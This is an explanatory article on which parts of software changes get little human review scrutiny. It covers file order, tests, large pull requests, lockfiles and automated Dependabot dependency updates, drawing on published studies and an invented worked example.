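# Low-scrutiny zones in software review and how automated agents change them

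## What is code review, and how can scrutiny be measured?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. The practice descends from code inspection, a stricter procedure described by Michael Fagan in 1976, in which a group met to go through a program line by line. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule, and most companies and open-source projects now use a lighter form. The author posts the change in a web tool, and one or two colleagues read it when they have time and comment on specific lines. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a process at Google that normally uses one reviewer per change and handles about 20,000 changes each working day.

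Inspections came with checklists and time set aside for reading. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014) that the lighter form requires neither, so each reviewer decides how closely to read. That decision is getting harder as the number of changes grows. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run tools and propose changes with some autonomy, accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

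### One pull request from proposal to merge

Suppose a developer called Ana works on a web application where people upload photographs, and large ones come out blurred. Ana's team keeps its code on GitHub, which calls a proposed change a pull request. The request stays open for review until someone merges it, or accepts it into the codebase.

Ana rewrites part of the resizing code and adds a test, a short program that resizes a sample photograph and checks the result. The fix also needs a newer release of an outside image library. Outside code that a program uses is called a dependency, and the team lists the dependencies it wants in a short file called the manifest. The manifest already allows the newer release, so Ana leaves it alone, but the lockfile changes. This is a file in which a tool records the exact version and source of every dependency, including transitive ones (those that other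 dependencies bring in). The new release also needs an extra component on the machine that runs the tests, so Ana adds four lines to the workflow file, which holds the instructions for continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each change.

GitHub shows reviewers a diff, which lists the lines Ana removed and added in each file. The diff has 674 lines: 38 in the source file, 22 in the test, 4 in the workflow file and 610 in the lockfile.

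Ana's team requires every pull request to have an approval and pass the required checks, here the CI build and the tests, before it can be merged. Both requirements are among the settings listed in GitHub's *About protected branches*. The team has also named code owners, people who must approve changes to particular files. When a pull request changes an owned file, GitHub automatically asks the owner for a review. If a file has several owners, approval from one of them is enough, and if it has none, anyone with write access can approve the change, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Ana's team has assigned the source and test files to the product group and the workflow file to the infrastructure group, but the lockfile has no owner.

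The checks pass within nine minutes. A bot comments that 14 packages in the lockfile have changed. The next morning Ben, from the product group, asks for a clearer variable name and points out that the new code fails on an empty image. Ana fixes both and Ben approves. Chloe, from the infrastructure group, approves without commenting. Ana had switched on auto-merge, which merges a pull request once its required checks and approvals are in place, so GitHub merges the pull request immediately, 26 hours after she opened it.

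### What review is for

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* reported a survey of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the main motive for code review for 44% of them, and 39% put improving the code first, for example its readability or consistency. But of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified, 29% suggested improvements and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Five comments were about security. Czerwonka and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found a similar share of defect comments at Microsoft, 15%.

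Review also spreads knowledge and controls what enters the codebase. Reviewers learn what is changing in code they do not write themselves, and authors learn from the comments. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the software secretly. Interviews at Google identified similar purposes, which *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) summarises as education, maintaining norms, gatekeeping and accident prevention. Gatekeeping there means setting and keeping boundaries around code and design choices. An unread file bypasses gatekeeping even if it turns out to be harmless, because no one decided to accept it.

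The balance between these purposes is changing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 71% agreed that they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Sixty-two percent felt that their exchanges with code authors had become less like mentoring. Reviewers who focus on design probably have even less reason to open a lockfile.

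### Four measures of scrutiny

A low-scrutiny zone is a kind of file or change that people routinely accept with little or no reading. Lockfiles, for example, would be a zone if they went unread across thousands of pull requests, but not if a reviewer skipped just one. A zone can also lie inside a pull request that someone otherwise reviewed well, so it may not show up in figures for whole pull requests. Researchers need a measure of scrutiny to find these zones, and studies use at least four.

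**Review coverage** is the share of merged changes that received any recorded human review. Ana's pull request counts as fully covered, including the lockfile. It would have counted as uncovered if Ana were an administrator and had merged it alone, which GitHub's rules allow by default. McIntosh and colleagues calculated coverage for releases of three open-source projects. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 10,003 of 10,163 changes had a review; in a release of VTK, a graphics library, 554 of 1,431 did. They then modelled the number of defects found in each component in the six months after release, allowing for factors such as its size, complexity and earlier defects. Low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component, but coverage had significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. Low participation, their term for how involved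 reviewers were, was associated with up to five extra defects. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that low coverage or participation caused the defects, but it gives a reason to examine what reviewers did as well as whether a review took place.

According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises software research, McIntosh and colleagues counted approval by the author alone, hasty review, and approval with no discussion as poor participation. These are worth measuring separately because a change can have one of these problems without the others.

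**Independence** means that someone other than the person who made or commissioned the change reviewed it. Ben and Chloe both qualify as independent reviewers. If Ana had told a coding agent to write the fix and then approved it alone, coverage would be the same but the review would not be independent, though researchers disagree about whether the operator (the person who gave the agent its task) should count as a reviewer. Part of the merged change would also have had no independent reader if Ana had added code after Ben's approval. GitHub can cancel approvals when the diff changes, or require approval from someone other than the last person to add code, but teams have to turn these settings on.

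**Depth** is how much reviewers engaged with the content, which studies usually estimate from comments and requested changes. Ana's pull request scores well on this measure because it received two human comments and each led to a revision. But both comments were about the same 38 lines, and no person commented on the other 636.

**Time** is easy to misread as a measure of scrutiny. The 26 hours between opening and merging include a night's sleep. Meta (2022) therefore separates "Time In Review", which is how long a change waits for its reviewers to act, from "Eyeball Time", which is how long they spend looking at it. Meta wanted to shorten the wait but worried that people would respond by rubber-stamping (approving as a formality), which would reduce Eyeball Time. Google's review tool likewise logs when someone opens it or views a diff. Public GitHub data do not record who looked at what,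 so studies of open-source projects mostly have to use the hours between events.

### What the records miss

Because Ana's pull request is invented, it is possible to set the record beside what happened.

| File | Lines changed | On record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | 38 | Approval, two comments | Ben read it for 12 minutes |
| Test | 22 | Approval, no comments | Ben glanced at it |
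| Workflow file | 4 | Owner's approval, no comments | Chloe spent 20 minutes on it and tried the new step on another machine |
| Lockfile | 610 | Approval, one comment | Nobody opened it; the comment came from a bot |

A researcher who counted comments would wrongly conclude that the lockfile received more scrutiny than the workflow file. Part of the error comes from the bot's comments. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that machine comments inflate apparent review effort unless researchers separate them from human ones. That separation is imperfect, and Sadowski and colleagues, who identified automated authors at Google by their names, accepted that they might miss some. The rest of the error comes from Chloe's silence, since careful readers who find nothing wrong often write nothing. Some discussion also happens outside the review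 tool. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers who needed to understand a change went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time.

Comments can also mislead in the other direction. Several developers interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird complained of reviewers who comment on formatting because it is easy, and one recalled reviewers who did this and missed security problems. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes a useful comment from a repaired problem, since the code's author may fix the problem only in part, or someone may later undo the fix.

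Coverage is also an incomplete measure. McIntosh and colleagues dropped two of the five projects they planned to study because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review. Such low figures might mean that most changes were not reviewed, or that the reviews took place somewhere the data did not cover.

Surveys can reveal some information about scrutiny that review records cannot. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Those reviews would look like any other approval in the records. One interviewee described hurried authors this way: "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But people may misjudge or misreport how carefully they review, and about nine in ten of those invited did not respond.

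Agarwal and colleagues analysed what developers write online about code review. They began with a single idea of "review rigor" but had to split it into depth (the attention a reviewer applies), effectiveness, efficiency and the reviewer's skill. Comment counts and timestamps are at best indirect evidence of depth, and even weaker evidence of whether a reviewer would have caught a serious fault. Experiments can test that directly, though in an artificial setting, by planting a known bug and counting who finds it. Bacchelli described such an experiment, run with collaborators, in a talk for Never Work in Theory. In everyday practice, a low-scrutiny zone is most credible when several measures agree.

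### Scrutiny and risk

A file that nobody reads is not necessarily dangerous. As a rough guide, the expected harm from a kind of change is a product of three quantities:

expected harm = (chance that the change is bad) × (chance that every check misses it) × (damage if it gets through)

Human scrutiny mainly affects the middle quantity, which also depends on other checks. Adams and colleagues list those used at Meta: automated tests, a staged rollout that exposes a change to a few users or machines before the rest, monitoring after release, and quick rollback. A spelling correction in the documentation can be merged unread because it could do very little damage. A change that slows down the home page may get past a reviewer but do limited harm, because monitoring will probably catch it within the hour.

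Meta's policy has moved in this direction. In 2022 the company wrote that every change must be reviewed. Adams and colleagues reported that by May 2026 Meta's automated system, RADAR, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR relies partly on a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Because RADAR selects the safest changes to begin with, these results don't show that human review adds nothing, but they do suggest that a company can identify a large class of changes that cause little harm even when they get little human scrutiny.

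A passing CI run is much weaker evidence for Ana's four lines in the lockfile and workflow file than for the resizing code. The new library code will run inside the application, but the tests cover only the parts of it that someone thought to test. The workflow file decides which tests run, so a mistake there could weaken the check that should catch it. Most of the protection for these lines came from Chloe's 20 minutes of review.

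## Which files in a change do reviewers check least?

GitHub and Gerrit, another widely used review tool, list changed files alphabetically. In a common project layout, Ana's pull request would show the workflow file first, then the lockfile, the source file and the test. Ben only glanced at the test, which came last, but nobody opened the lockfile, which came second. If real reviewers behave like this, a file's position explains only part of what they skip, and its type and the size of the whole change may matter too. Researchers have studied all three factors, mostly by counting comments, so most of the figures omit people like Chloe who read without commenting.

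### Position in the file list

Interest in file order grew partly out of work on tests. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini (2019) reported an experiment in which some developers read the tests before the production code, the code that users run. They found more of the defects in the tests than the other developers did and the same proportion of defects in the production code, but raised fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Bacchelli (2022) pointed out in a talk that reading tests first might only offset a prejudice against them, in which case order might make no difference to production code.

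*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that files nearer the top of a pull request received more review comments. The dataset held 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, but only 26,685 had any review comment from a person, and the analysis concentrated on pull requests with two to ten files. The researchers ignored bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion thread, so that one long argument would not make a file look closely read. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that comments always decrease down the list. It was −0.152 for the first version of each pull request, before reviewers had asked for any changes. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a reanalysis of the same data,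 estimates that comments fall by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first.

But alphabetical order tends to put tests late in the list, and reviewers comment less on tests anyway. So Fregnan and colleagues fitted a model that accounted for whether a file was a test, how many lines had changed and how many people were commenting. Position still mattered, and the model's coefficients imply that in a five-file pull request, the odds of receiving any comment were about a quarter lower for the last file than for a similar file at the top. (The odds are the number of files with a comment divided by the number without.) Being a test made a bigger difference, roughly halving the odds.

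The second step was a controlled experiment in which developers reviewed an invented Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, without being told that two of the files contained bugs. In one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement caused the code to apply the rule for unlisted countries to British orders as well, which doubled the shipping charge. One randomly chosen group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw the reverse. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 completed it and passed a filter for serious attempts.

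When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found its bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding the bug were 64% lower when the file came last. Because the order was assigned at random, this is good evidence that the file's position caused people to miss the bug.

When the missing "break" was in the first file, 26 of 50 people found it, compared with 24 of 56 when it was in the last. The difference is not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug takes less effort to find. A reviewer can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, but has to compare the discount code with its documentation to see that anything is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from the odds of finding the bug being about 30% lower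 in the first file than in the last to being about three times as high. Position may therefore have had no effect on the missing "break", or as large an effect as on the discount bug.

The participants also kept the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Asked afterwards, 73% rejected the idea that file position had influenced whether they found the discount bug. Developers seem more willing to acknowledge the risk in general. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) report in *Does Order Matter?* that 64% of the 1,355 developers in their earlier survey were worried or unsure about whether the default order made them overlook bugs.

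The effect of file position looks weaker in a large commercial project. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) collected 51,566 reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming environment made by JetBrains, and analysed the 9,475 that involved more than one file and had comments on the changed files. The correlation between position and comments was −0.121, and the alphabetical list placed commented files only slightly higher than a random order would have. The correlation was weak partly because the average review changed about 15 files and had comments on fewer than two. With so many files tied at zero comments, it could never have come close to −1. Even so, position can account for only a small part of where reviewers comment.

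It is harder to tell whether position leads to more bugs in everyday work. Rahman and colleagues followed files from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fail". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, against 61.5% of files in position 30. The overall difference was very small, and some of it may be unrelated to position, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file. The measure also labels 57% of all the files as buggy, which probably includes many cases where the reviewer missed nothing.

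### Tests

The evidence on tests is more consistent. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) collected more than 300,000 reviews from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, three projects that use Gerrit. It compared files in reviews that had at least one comment, fewer than 50 files and a reviewer other than the author. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 68,892 pull requests from six GitHub projects, including the data-analysis library Pandas and the code editor VSCode.

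| Files that received a comment | Gerrit (Spadini and colleagues) | GitHub (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, changed together with tests | 43% | 36% |
| Tests, changed together with production files | 29% | 27% |
| Production files, changed without tests | 44% | 39% |
| Tests, changed without production files | 48% | 38% |

When a change contained both production files and tests, the odds of a comment were 1.90 times higher for production files on Gerrit and 1.54 times higher on GitHub. When a change contained only tests, reviewers commented on them about as often as on production code. Reviewers therefore seem willing and able to review tests, but seem to pass over them when there is also production code to read. However, people who submit changes containing only tests may also differ from other authors.

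Sun and colleagues describe attention on GitHub as more balanced because the ratio between production and test files was more even than on Gerrit. Tests did not receive more attention, however. Both kinds of file received comments less often on GitHub, and the difference was larger for production files. The six projects also varied widely. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, tests were slightly more likely than production files to receive a comment when both were in the same change, while in VSCode the odds for production files were nearly three times higher.

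Spadini and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, eight of them from companies. Five said they sometimes don't look at the tests at all, because it is enough to see that there are some. One of them described trusting the developer who wrote the test, then added "maybe we trust too much sometimes". Others said that a bug in production leads to a call from a manager or a customer, while a bug in a test is usually a problem only for the developers. Reviewing tests can also be slow, because most tests are all new code and the review tool doesn't show them next to the code they exercise.

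Reading order probably makes this worse. Seven of the interviewees start with production code and three with tests. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined the order in which reviewers comment on GitHub. Among reviews that were not in alphabetical order and covered both kinds of file, 29% dealt with all the tests first, and most of the others began with production files. Tests therefore often come at the end of a review even when the reviewer doesn't follow the tool's file order.

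Lighter review of tests matters because defects in tests are not rare. When Spadini and colleagues modelled which files would later have defects, whether a file was a test was the least informative of nine predictors, and how much the file had changed was the most informative. Some faulty tests only raise false alarms, but others pass when they should fail and so hide bugs in the production code.

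### Reliance on passing checks

Sun and colleagues also asked whether reviewers paid less attention to tests after a project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, launched in 2019. They compared the 12 months before and after each project added its first GitHub Actions file, leaving out 15 days on either side. In Pandas and Spark, a data-processing system, the share of changed tests that received a comment dropped immediately, and in Spark it kept falling. In VSCode, TensorFlow and Flink, another data-processing system, the typical share was already at or near zero, so it had little room to fall.

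Across all six projects, there was no statistically significant shift in review comments from tests to production code (p = 0.537). Sun and colleagues then excluded VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 review comments in the project's whole history were on tests. Without it, the odds of a comment on production files relative to tests rose significantly at adoption, by about 39% (p = 0.007). This result calls for caution because they dropped a project after seeing the first result, but the estimate was similar with VSCode included, and excluding it mainly improved precision. There was no clear further trend in the following months.

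The researchers' explanation is that reviewers came to trust tests by default once they passed, so automated checks replaced human ones. Some of that trust would be sensible. Spadini and colleagues classified 600 comments on tests, and about 54 concerned defects. Of these, 43% were about severe problems, such as a wrong file path that makes a test fail completely. An automated run reports that kind of failure without a reviewer's help. But another 14% were about wrong assertions, the statements that specify a test's expected result, and a test with a wrong assertion can still pass. If Ana's test checked only that the resizing code produced a photograph, it would pass even if the photograph was still blurred.

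Sun and colleagues compared samples of review comments on tests from before and after adoption, and found less discussion of both test improvements and defects afterwards. If reviewers had handed over only the mechanical checks, they should have kept commenting on what the tests covered and how good they were, so the decline fits over-reliance better than a sensible division of labour. However, nobody asked the reviewers why they commented less, and some may have read the tests and been satisfied.

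The timing is also ambiguous. A project's first GitHub Actions file doesn't necessarily mark the start of automated testing, since the project may already have used another CI service. Pandas and Spark both adopted GitHub Actions in the second half of 2019, so something else that happened around then could have affected both. The developers who admitted to skipping tests in 2018 did so before GitHub Actions existed, and they cited trust in colleagues and pressure to deliver features. Automation probably reinforced an existing habit. Sun and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems write more of the tests.

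### The size of the change

Each file also gets less attention when a pull request contains more files. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held, a file in a 15-file pull request would have 60% lower odds of a comment than one in a 5-file pull request. Among files that received comments, the number of comments fell by 1.7% for each additional file.

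Fatigue is not the only possible explanation for this decline. A reviewer who leaves two comments on every pull request, whatever its size, would produce a similar one. Large pull requests also tend to include files with trivial edits, such as a name changed in 20 places, that don't need a comment. The model controlled for whether a file later appeared to have a bug, but not for the file's type or how many of its lines had changed.

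In the model by Fregnan and colleagues, a file with 100 more added lines had about twice the odds of receiving a comment. But a file with 120 new lines has six times as much new code as one with 20, so each line in it probably gets less discussion. Reviewers may also be more likely to overlook a file when the review includes many. In 235 of the IntelliJ IDEA reviews studied by Bagirov and colleagues, reviewers commented on a file only in a later round, having apparently passed over it in the first. Those reviews involved 21 files on average, compared with 15 in the whole set.

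It is less clear whether thinner attention lets more bugs through. Using their loose measure of hidden bugs, Rahman and colleagues found the highest rates, above 60%, in pull requests with two or three files. The rate fell to 35% at ten files and was back above 59% in pull requests with more than 20. They suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. Small pull requests may also often belong to a series of quick repairs, so the next change to the same file would likely be a fix even if the reviewer missed nothing. The overall relationship between file count and hidden bugs was weak, and the researchers warn against treating ten files as a target.

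### Files that later prove defective

Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files*, compared how defective and clean files had been reviewed, using 11,736 reviews of changes to 24,486 files in Qt. Files that later turned out to have defects had received less rigorous reviews than clean files. "Risky" files, which had past defects, had also been reviewed less rigorously. In both defective and clean files, reviewers tended to raise more points about future maintenance, such as documentation, than about faulty behaviour.

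Lax reviews may well have let the defects in, but a review cannot cause a defect that came before it, so the result for risky files needs another explanation. The same files may always have had lax reviews. Or some parts of Qt may have been old, tangled and understood by few people, which would lead to more defects and shorter reviews even if the reviews themselves made no difference. Deadlines could also cause both. Researchers can count only the defects that somebody finds, and people find more of them in heavily used code.

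By contrast, in later data from Rahman and colleagues, files with an apparent hidden bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. Reviewers may have sensed that these files were difficult, commented on them and still missed the bug. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they come from different projects and use different measures of review and defects. But together they make it hard to treat a missing comment as a sign of a future defect. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues had far fewer participants than Qt had reviews, but it supports a stronger causal conclusion because it randomized which file came last.

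### Evidence for each zone

Lockfiles and workflow files are largely absent from this research. Spadini and colleagues excluded configuration files and files in JSON, a data format that some lockfiles use. Sun and colleagues dropped pull requests that changed only configuration or documentation, and Fregnan and colleagues' main model covered only Java files. One exception, *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021), found that program files in OpenStack changed more during review than configuration or documentation files. Reviewers may have concentrated on the programs, or the other files may have needed fewer corrections.

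In the table, confidence refers to whether people really give the zone less scrutiny, and not to whether harm follows.

| Zone | Evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files late in the list | Experiment and comment records (Fregnan and colleagues); comment records (Bagirov and colleagues) | 36% found the discount bug in the last file, 61% in the first; no significant effect for the other bug; correlations with comments of −0.12 to −0.20 | High that the effect exists, moderate on its size |
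| Tests changed together with production code | Comment records from nine projects (Spadini and colleagues; Sun and colleagues); interviews | Odds of a comment 1.5 to 1.9 times higher for production files | High overall, but projects vary widely |
| Tests after adoption of GitHub Actions | Before-and-after comparison of six projects (Sun and colleagues) | Relative odds for production files up 39% without VSCode; no significant change with it | Low to moderate |
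| Files in large pull requests | Comment records from 182 projects (Rahman and colleagues) | Odds of a comment 8.7% lower for each extra file | High for fewer comments, moderate for less careful reading |
| Files with past or future defects | Reviews in Qt (Thongtanunam and colleagues); comment records from 182 projects (Rahman and colleagues) | Less rigorous review in Qt; 17% higher odds of a comment in the 182 projects | Low, because the results point in different directions |
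| Configuration and documentation | Revisions during review in OpenStack (*Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*) | Fewer changes during review than in program files | Low |

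## How closely are automated dependency updates reviewed?

Many projects leave dependency updates to a bot, which opens a separate pull request for each one. These pull requests contain very little to read, though reviewers might read them more carefully than updates inside larger changes, since tests get more attention when a change contains nothing else. The diff shows a new version number in the manifest or new lines in the lockfile, while the new code is in a package registry, a public store from which developers' tools download dependencies. Most of the research concerns npm, the registry for JavaScript.

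### From new release to merged update

Version updates, one of two kinds of update that GitHub's bot Dependabot handles, keep dependencies current. A project turns them on by adding a configuration file, and GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* lists the settings, such as which package managers to watch and how often. Dependabot checks the registry on that schedule. When it finds a newer release, it edits the manifest, the lockfile or both, and opens a pull request. The description includes notes on each release since the one the project uses. It may also include a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed when other public projects made the same update.

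*Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dependabot makes security updates. GitHub keeps a database of known vulnerabilities in published packages, and builds a list of each project's direct and transitive dependencies from its manifest and lockfile. If a dependency matches an entry in the database, Dependabot alerts the project and opens a pull request that updates it to the lowest version without the vulnerability. A version update normally moves a dependency to the latest version instead.

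Either kind of pull request triggers the project's CI, and then a person or an automated tool has to merge it. An early version of the bot, Dependabot Preview, had an auto-merge option, off by default, that merged an update once CI passed. GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019 and refused to include the option in the version it built into its site. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports GitHub's reason, which was that auto-merge lets malicious dependencies spread without maintainers supervising. Projects can still auto-merge updates with the general setting that Ana used, or with a workflow or separate app that merges Dependabot's pull requests. If a project requires passing checks but no human approval, new code can go from the registry into the product without anyone looking at the pull request.

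The tests are then the main check. A passing run is evidence of compatibility, but it gives little evidence that the new code is benign. If a new release of Ana's image library resized photographs correctly but also copied passwords from the machine it ran on, Ana's test would still pass. The compatibility score has the same weakness because it only pools test results from other projects, so a malicious release could score 100%.

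### How many updates projects merge, and how fast

Early users of update bots ignored or turned down most of the pull requests they got. Mirhosseini and Parnin's 2017 paper, *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, studied 7,470 JavaScript projects, of which 2,578 used a bot called Greenkeeper, 3,619 displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were out of date, and 1,273 did neither. Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool. They merged 32% of the bot's pull requests that had a CI build, which is the figure later papers quote, and 27% of those that didn't.

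Developers had some reason for caution, since 24% of the builds failed. Projects that used Greenkeeper also went back to older versions more often than the others, typically after two or three days, which suggests that some updates passed the tests and then caused problems. The 62 developers Mirhosseini and Parnin surveyed were most concerned that an update would break their code.

Later studies of Dependabot found much higher merge rates. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers 15,243 security pull requests opened in 2,904 JavaScript projects between June 2017 and April 2020. Projects had merged 65% of the 13,003 that were no longer open, in a median time of one day. The other 35% were not necessarily read and rejected, because Dependabot had replaced about half of them with newer pull requests and projects had already made the update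 by hand in another 30%. Only 3% of the unmerged pull requests failed because of tests.

He et al. studied 540,665 Dependabot pull requests from 1,823 projects, up to February 2022. Projects merged 70% of the 502,752 that did not fix a known vulnerability, half of them within about four hours. They merged 74% to 76% of security updates, depending on whether the project had version updates switched on at the time. These rates are probably higher than those for GitHub as a whole, because the sample included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests.

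*Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest merge rate for Dependabot: 57% of 4,195 security updates in 978 actively maintained JavaScript projects between June 2019 and May 2020. *Securing Dependencies* extends the analysis but uses the same data, so it does not independently confirm the result. About half of the fixes made by merging Dependabot's pull requests took no more than a day, while half of those developers made by hand took at least a month and a half.

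In the later paper, Mohayeji and colleagues also searched for merged updates that projects had reversed, and found none. They take this to mean that the updates needed no further work. That is reasonable for compatibility, but the lack of reversals doesn't rule out harmful releases that broke nothing.

Projects with both tests and CI merged only slightly more of their security updates than projects with neither, an average of 58% compared with 55%. This suggests that many projects merge updates quickly without much automated evidence. It doesn't show that developers ignore test results, because a project's tests may not cover the code that uses a given dependency.

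### Merged by a bot, merged by a person, or read

Public records often show whether a tool merged a dependency update, but they don't show whether a person who merged one reviewed it carefully. If an update was merged after four hours, a tool may have been waiting for a slow test run. A person may also have merged it as soon as they saw that the tests had passed, or after spending 20 minutes on the release notes.

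None of these studies estimates how common auto-merge is across GitHub. The closest figure is from He and colleagues, who found that third-party auto-merge tools had merged 8.17% of pull requests. They don't say whether this is a share of all the Dependabot pull requests in their data or only some of them. The figure is also several years old and comes from projects that were unusually receptive to Dependabot.

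The evidence that auto-merge speeds up merging is better. In the model by Alfadel and colleagues, the odds that a merged security update was merged within four days were nearly four times as high when the project used Dependabot Preview's auto-merge option. Mohayeji and colleagues suspect that the loss of this option is the main reason the merge rate they found was lower than the earlier study's, but they did not test this.

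In a study by He and colleagues, people took some action on 72% of pull requests, usually within a day. This is weak evidence that anyone read them, because adding a label counts as an action. Tools did not merge all of the other 28%, since Dependabot closes many of its own pull requests when a newer release appears.

Their survey of 131 developers is more informative about habits. About 74% agreed that Dependabot's pull requests don't take much work to review and merge, and 85% said they respond quickly when an update is safe to merge. One wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests". Others treated the pull requests as notifications and did the updates themselves. They paid more attention, but mainly to whether the project still worked afterwards.

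Projects merged only 30% of pull requests with a compatibility score below 80%, and more than 80% of those with a score of at least 95%. This difference does not show that people read the page. A low score means that the update failed other projects' tests, so it probably failed this project's tests too, and that alone could have stopped the merge. The score was also unknown for 96.6% of pull requests, and projects merged 70% of those.

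How developers treat riskier updates also gives some evidence of how closely they review them. Alfadel and colleagues found that neither the severity of the vulnerability nor the size of the version jump was significantly associated with how fast a project merged the update. A developer weighing each update would presumably take longer over a major release, which is more likely to break things. Mohayeji and colleagues found that projects dealt with critical vulnerabilities sooner than minor ones. But they timed every kind of fix, including fixes by hand, and maintainers can see the severity label without opening any code, so the results are compatible with maintainers triaging updates carefully without reading them.

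These studies measured attention to the pull request, but not how often reviewers check the new code itself. To do that, a reviewer would have to find the package's repository and compare the two versions there, or download both from the registry.

### Did anyone review the new code upstream?

Merging an update without reading it is easier to defend if the package's maintainers reviewed the code before releasing it. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) presents Depdive, a tool for checking whether they did. Depdive takes two successive versions of a package from the registry and uses release tags to find the matching points in the package's GitHub repository. It then traces each changed line to the commit that introduced it.

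Depdive counts a commit as reviewed if it finds any one of four signs of a second person. These are a review on GitHub, a pull request that someone other than its author merged, a commit that someone other than its author added to the repository, and a record from another review tool such as Gerrit. The result is a kind of review coverage that counts lines instead of merged changes:

coverage of an update = (changed lines from reviewed commits) ÷ (all changed lines that Depdive can trace to a commit)

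The researchers ran the tool on up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries, using data from late 2021. They could analyse 24,944 updates, about three-quarters of those they selected, and calculate coverage for 24,610. Median coverage was 27%. About 11% of the updates were fully reviewed, and 36.5% had no reviewed lines.

| Registry | Median coverage | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
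|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

The npm figure may be too low, because many npm packages contain JavaScript that a tool generated from source code in another form, and Depdive cannot trace generated files. For some packages it could check little more than the manifest. Median coverage was only 6.1% even among npm updates where every file had a counterpart in the repository. Imtiaz and Williams think this may also be too low, because it leaves out projects that generate their JavaScript, and those may be more likely to review their code.

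A fifth of all the updates, and about a third of those on npm and PyPI, contained at least one untraceable file, meaning one that was in the published package but not at the same place in the repository. Most of these seem to have been generated code, compiled programs or files that someone included by accident, but even a careful reader of the repository would not have seen them.

Depdive may also underestimate coverage because some reviews happen where it doesn't check. Of 96 maintainers who answered a survey about the results for their package, seven said they had reviewed the code somewhere else. But Depdive may overestimate coverage too. Nearly a third of the reviewed commits qualified because a second person had merged the pull request, and that person may not have read it. Depdive also counts a Dependabot pull request as reviewed if a human merged it. Two of the maintainers objected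 to this, reasonably, given how people merge such updates.

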